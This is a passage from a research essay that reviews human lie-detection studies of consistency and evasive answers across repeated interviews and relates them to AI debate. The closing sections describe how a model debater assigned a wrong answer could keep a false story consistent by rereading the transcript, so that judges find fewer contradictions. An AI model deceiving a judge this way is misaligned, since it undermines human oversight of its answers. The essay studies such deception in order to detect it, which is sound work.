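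To connect these types of change with lying, an experimenter has to count them in both true and false accounts. Dianiska and Meissner did this in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*. Their participants went on a scavenger hunt through two pairs of university buildings. In an interview, they then told the truth about one pair and invented a visit to a third pair. Whoever seemed to give the most believable account would win $25. A week later, 70 of them described the real and invented visits again.

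The participants repeated 19.6 details on average when they told the truth and 16.9 when they lied. The true accounts were longer, which may explain some of this difference. Liars and truth tellers did not differ reliably in how many details they dropped or added. The style of the first interview had a larger effect. Participants who had answered follow-up questions dropped more details a week later than those who had told their story again in reverse order. Dianiska and Meissner coded contradictions as a fourth category, but their analysis compares only the other three. It therefore supports the warning against treating omissions and additions as signs of lying, but doesn't show whether liars contradict themselves more.

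### An interview that liars could not rehearse for

In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (2016), Jaume Masip and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments had made it too easy for liars to repeat their stories. The liars knew that more interviews were coming, and they could prepare for the questions, which were about central parts of the story. The first interview also took place soon after the event and the second only four days later, which helped the liars remember their false story. Masip and colleagues designed an interview without these advantages.

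In one experiment, 48 criminology students were split into two groups. Half, the guilty group, used a key to enter a seminar room and stole a wallet. The other half spent the time in an office playing Tetris, doing arithmetic, looking up "dinosaur" on Wikipedia and watching part of a documentary. All 48 then had to convince an interviewer that they had been in the office. Those who failed had to write at least a page about their least favourite school course.

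Before the interview, the guilty students could ask the experimenter anything about the office tasks. Only five of their 215 questions were about peripheral details, which someone could change without changing the story. The interviewer then asked eight central questions, such as what the first task was, and eight peripheral ones, such as how many chairs were in the room. The interviewer timed the answers and warned that delays would look suspicious. This was meant to increase the mental effort of lying, since inventing an answer takes longer than remembering one.

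A week later, another interviewer asked the same questions without warning. Only nine of the 48 students said they had considered that they might be interviewed again.

| Questions | Same answer both times: truth tellers | Same answer both times: liars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89% | 71% |
| Central | 93% | 67% |
| Peripheral | 86% | 76% |

Under these conditions liars were clearly less consistent than truth tellers. But on the peripheral questions, which liars had not prepared for, the difference was small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). This was the opposite of what Masip and colleagues had predicted, because they expected liars to struggle most with those questions. One explanation is that people remember an answer better when they have had to make it up themselves, so a lie told under pressure can become a stable part of the story.

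An interviewer who treated any changed answer as proof of lying would wrongly accuse most truth tellers. Truth tellers changed 11% of their answers, or almost two out of 16. If the changes were independent, about 85% of truth tellers would change at least one answer. The number of changes was more useful, since liars averaged between four and five. A statistical model that used only this number classified 69% of the students correctly.

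A debate judge has one advantage over this model, because the judge can compare two speakers and knows that one has the wrong answer. If the students' consistency scores roughly followed bell curves with the averages and spreads that Masip and colleagues report, the truth teller would score higher than the liar in about 79% of random pairs.

These figures still overstate how well contradictions alone reveal deception. The coders counted an answer as inconsistent whenever its meaning changed, so a student who said "yellow" in the first interview and "I don't remember" in the second was inconsistent, although the two answers don't contradict each other. Masip and colleagues do not separate such cases from real contradictions.

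### Evasion and ignorance were stronger cues

Liars gave evasive answers to 28% of the questions and truth tellers to 6%. Evasive answers contained no useful information. Examples are "I don't know" and, in reply to a question about which wall the poster was on, "there was no poster". A statistical model that used only these answers classified 87.5% of the students correctly, far more than the model based on consistency.

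Evasion also distorted the measure of consistency. A liar who said "I don't know" in both interviews counted as consistent, and so looked more honest. When Masip and colleagues combined the two cues, so that only repeated answers with some content counted as a sign that a student was honest, the model's accuracy rose to 94%.

The best cue was whether the answers were right. Truth tellers answered 84% of the questions correctly and liars 33%, and their scores did not overlap. Like the quotations in the story debates, this cue tests for evidence mismatches, because using it requires knowing what was in the office.

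These high rates would probably be lower in other settings. The experiment was small, and the liars had to claim an experience they knew about only from the questions they had thought to ask. A guilty suspect who had spent an hour in the same office on another day could have described the poster and the chairs.

The interviewers themselves were no better at telling liars from truth tellers than people usually are. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 71% of the truth tellers but only 40% of the liars. No interviewer met the same suspect twice, so they couldn't compare a suspect's two interviews.

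### Teaching people to count inconsistencies

The follow-up, *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (2018), tested whether people could use these cues as well as the statistical models had. Masip and colleagues gave the transcripts to 475 psychology students and 142 Spanish police officers. Each person read both interviews with 12 suspects, half of whom were liars. The two answers to each question were printed side by side.

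Some groups received instructions to count a particular cue and compare the total with a cutoff from the first study, while another group received no instructions. Nobody judged suspects both before and after receiving instructions, so the effect of the instructions can only be estimated by comparing separate groups.

| Basis for the verdict | Students | Police officers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of all answers | 65% | 60% |
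| Consistency of central answers | 74% | 72% |
| Own judgement, no instructions | 76% | 77% |
| Evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
| Consistency and evasive answers combined | 88% | 93% |
| A list of the correct answers | 99% | 99% |

People who counted every inconsistency did worse than people who had no instructions. They recognised liars fairly well but wrongly accused many truth tellers, because they saw inconsistencies in honest answers to the peripheral questions. The trained coders in the first study had found far fewer of these inconsistencies, and Masip and colleagues can't explain the difference. The readers made these mistakes even though the answers were short and printed next to each other. False alarms of this kind could be more common in a debate, where a judge has to compare whole speeches.

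The uninstructed readers also relied on consistency. In this group, 90% of the students mentioned consistency or inconsistency between the two interviews as a reason for their verdicts. But they were free to decide which changes mattered, and many also noticed doubt, vagueness or a lack of knowledge. The layout may have helped them too, because printing the answers in two columns made the changes much easier to find. A few compared suspects with one another, since the innocent ones had all done the same tasks and gave similar answers. Excluding the students who reported doing this lowered the group's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

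Evasive answers accounted for most of the benefit of instruction. Adding consistency as a cue raised accuracy by one point among the students and eight among the officers, but neither increase was statistically reliable. Evasion also has the practical advantage that an interviewer can notice it in a single interview. The 93 officers who had served for 15 years or more showed much the same pattern as everyone else.

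### Suspects questioned separately

Vernham and colleagues found 20 published studies of what people say when they lie as a group, most of them about pairs. The repeat and reconstruct strategies explain why lying groups are often as consistent as honest ones, and sometimes more consistent, when interviewers question the members separately. Honest groups rarely feel the need to prepare, because they expect their memories to match. Liars agree on a simple story and keep their answers vague to avoid contradicting each other. A terrorist training manual that British police found in 2000 similarly advises group members to practise answers to likely questions and to keep to the cover story even when an interrogator shows them evidence.

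In one of these studies, people who judged pairs of adults were right between 52.5% and 70% of the time, depending on the condition. They tended to do better when they gave a verdict after each interview than when they waited until the end, possibly because they noticed more inconsistencies. The evidence for this difference is weak, since it varies between the few available studies and is sometimes not statistically significant.

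Liars were easier to detect with questions they had not expected. In one experiment, interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed less than honest pairs on unexpected questions, such as where things were in a room, but just as much on expected ones. This method correctly classified roughly 60% to 80% of suspects. Most later studies found the same pattern, though in one, honest groups were more consistent on both kinds of question.

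The questions must be ones an honest person can answer. Two friends who really had lunch together will probably agree about where they sat, but may disagree about the colour of the waiter's tie. Masip and colleagues make the same point about evasive answers, and recommend asking only about details that almost every witness noticed and still remembers.

Of the human experiments, these most resemble questioning isolated copies of a debater. The debater's assigned answer corresponds to a rehearsed alibi. The experiments support asking the copies about details that the assignment doesn't specify.

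### A debater does not have to remember

The week-long delay, the surprise and the time limit all worked by making it harder for liars to remember or invent their answers. A model debater can normally read the whole transcript as it writes its next speech, so it can repeat a false claim word for word without rehearsing. This lets it use the repeat strategy better than any human suspect can. The human debaters in the story experiments could also read the transcript.

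The transcript also helps the correct debater, who can check the source text instead of relying on memory. Both debaters should therefore contradict themselves less often, and the gap between their rates should shrink. In Masip and colleagues' first study, liars changed 29% of their answers and truth tellers changed 11%. A judge who saw one pair of answers from each side and applied the crude rule from the first section would be right 59% of the time. If a transcript prevented nine tenths of the changes on both sides, the rates would fall to 2.9% and 1.1%, and the judge would be right only 51% of the time.

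The timing of a debate also favours the liar. Masip and colleagues describe two experiments in which interviewers asked the same unexpected questions in three interviews, with almost no break between them. That is closer to the pace of a debate than a week's delay is. Liars and truth tellers were equally consistent. The questions were unexpected only the first time, and nobody had time to forget their answers.

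Debaters also know more than the guilty students did. The students had never been in the office, but both debaters in a story debate have read the story. An incorrect debater can describe the setting, the characters and the order of events as accurately as its opponent, and has to depart from the text only where the text contradicts its assigned answer. It will have less need to say "I don't know", so evasion may also be a weaker cue in debates than it was in these interviews.

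A model that has a record can still contradict itself. GPT-4o often did so in the long guessing game, even when Huang and colleagues told it the object at every step. A model can overlook part of the transcript or reason badly about what it implies, and an opponent can keep raising points that the false story does not cover. Experiments that make people forget their lies give little indication of how often such reasoning errors would cause contradictions.
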